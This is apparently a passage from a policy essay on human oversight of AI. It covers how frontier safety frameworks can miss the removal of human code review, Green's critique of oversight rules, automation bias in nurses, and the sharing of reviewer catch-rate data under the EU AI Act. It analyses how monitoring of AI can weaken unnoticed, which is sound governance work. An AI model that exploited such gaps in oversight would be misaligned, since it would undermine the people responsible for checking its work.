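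Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is based on *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without adequate safeguards. The company reviews the safety argument before it releases a model that has reached one of these levels. The September 2025 revision extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The trigger is still what the model can do, so if the company's researchers began reading less of the same model's work, that would not trigger a review by itself.

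The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, and for further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. A regular report can reveal a change in human review that nobody recognised as important at the time, but only if the staff who write it check every safeguard again. Anthropic moved away from mandatory human code review between two such reports, and the blogger thezvi had to infer the change from a description of the automated reviewer.

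Regular reports can also be slow to reflect changes. If a company drops a human check a week after its latest report, it may rely on an outdated safety argument for almost six months. A policy could close most of that gap by also requiring the company to revisit the argument before anyone removes or automates a human check that the latest report relies on. This requirement would miss a gradual decline in attention or skill, but the regular reports could catch that if the company measured it.

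### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, disputes the assumption in all of these regimes that human oversight is worth having. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examines 41 policies and argues that people cannot reliably do what most of them require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then. Requiring oversight can therefore make matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm that might otherwise have met more resistance, while the errors still get through. It also shifts blame from those who chose the algorithm to the person overseeing it.

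The Uber crash fits the last part of this argument, since the Safety Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Many people who work on AI governance also worry about false reassurance. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes one critic who says too many people treat oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

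Green gives stronger evidence that human oversight often fails than that it legitimises bad systems. To show that it legitimises them, one would need evidence that agencies adopted algorithms they would have rejected without an overseer. An overseer can also be useful without catching many errors, for example by hearing an applicant's complaint or switching off a system that has obviously failed. And reviewers sometimes catch most of a system's errors, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did with the weaker AI system.

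One reply is to require proof that oversight works along with the oversight itself, and Green proposes something similar. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight is effective. The public could then review and reject the agency's case. Under such a rule, the statement "a recruiter reviews every rejection" would not count as evidence of effective oversight until someone had measured how many wrongful rejections recruiters catch.

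The proof would have to cover cases in which the AI is wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. When an AI system's predictions were most accurate, participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. A fall of 100 percent means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall means they worried more about patients who were not in danger than about those who were. The average across all cases could look acceptable despite these failures.

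The researchers who developed this testing method wrote the commentary, and the participants rated old cases rather than current patients. The commentary criticizes Article 14 because it calls for oversight without examining how AI affects people's decisions. That is slightly unfair, since the article mentions automation bias, but the article does not require anyone to test real overseers for it.

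Proof obtained before release also goes out of date. Wu and colleagues point out that audit trails, disclosure and sign-off rules depend on reviewers remaining able to use them, but do not address whether redesigning the work erodes that ability. If a law required proof only once, approval would rest on the assumption that the workflow stays the same. The retailer could show that three recruiters rescue 30 of 40 applicants, win approval and then dismiss two of the recruiters.

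Requiring regular proof that human checks work would take a lot of staff time, and small organisations would struggle most to provide it. The plan for the ten engineers takes about 11 hours a week, which a town with two benefits officers could not spare. A regulator could limit the requirement to decisions that do serious harm and are hard to reverse. It would also have to decide what happens when the evidence shows that a human check doesn't work. If an automated check catches far more errors than people do, as in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, it may be sensible to use the automated check. The EU would still require human oversight for a high-risk system, and under Green's argument the person overseeing it should not count as a safeguard without evidence that the oversight works.

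### Who has the evidence

The escaped-error formula uses the system's error rate and the reviewers' catch rate, which are usually held by different organisations. The provider tests the system, while the deployer employs the reviewers and decides how much time they have. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them. The retailer's provider may therefore continue to rely on an assessment that assumed three recruiters, without the retailer knowing that the assessment depended on that number.

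Sharing the data is difficult. Activity logs may contain personal information that a deployer cannot legally pass on without consent, and AI companies often promise business customers to keep their usage private. The deployer also has little reason to report poor results. If a retailer reports that its recruiter reverses only a quarter of wrongful rejections, it supplies evidence that it may have broken Article 26.

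Providers could make better use of their instructions to deployers, who must follow them and use them as the basis for monitoring the system. If a provider included the lowest catch rate at which the safety assessment holds, and how to measure it, deployers would have to track that rate. A fall below the minimum would then be a reason to inform the provider, and possibly to suspend use. This would require no change in the law, but the provider might lose customers to a competitor with less demanding instructions. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and the Commission could use them to ask every provider to include this information.

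The provider could also supply test cases with known errors and ask customers to report only their totals, which would avoid most of the privacy problem. If 50 customers each tested their reviewers on 16 errors, and the reviewers caught 80 percent overall, the provider would know the average catch rate to within about 3 percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if reviewers at the same customer tend to miss the same errors. Sixteen errors are too few to judge any one customer, so each customer would still have to measure its own reviewers over a longer period.

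A developer that uses its own model internally can measure both the model's errors and how often its reviewers catch them. Anthropic, for example, can do this for Claude's code without asking customers for data. Privacy law and commercial secrecy are therefore much weaker reasons for leaving the catch rate out of an assessment of internal use.
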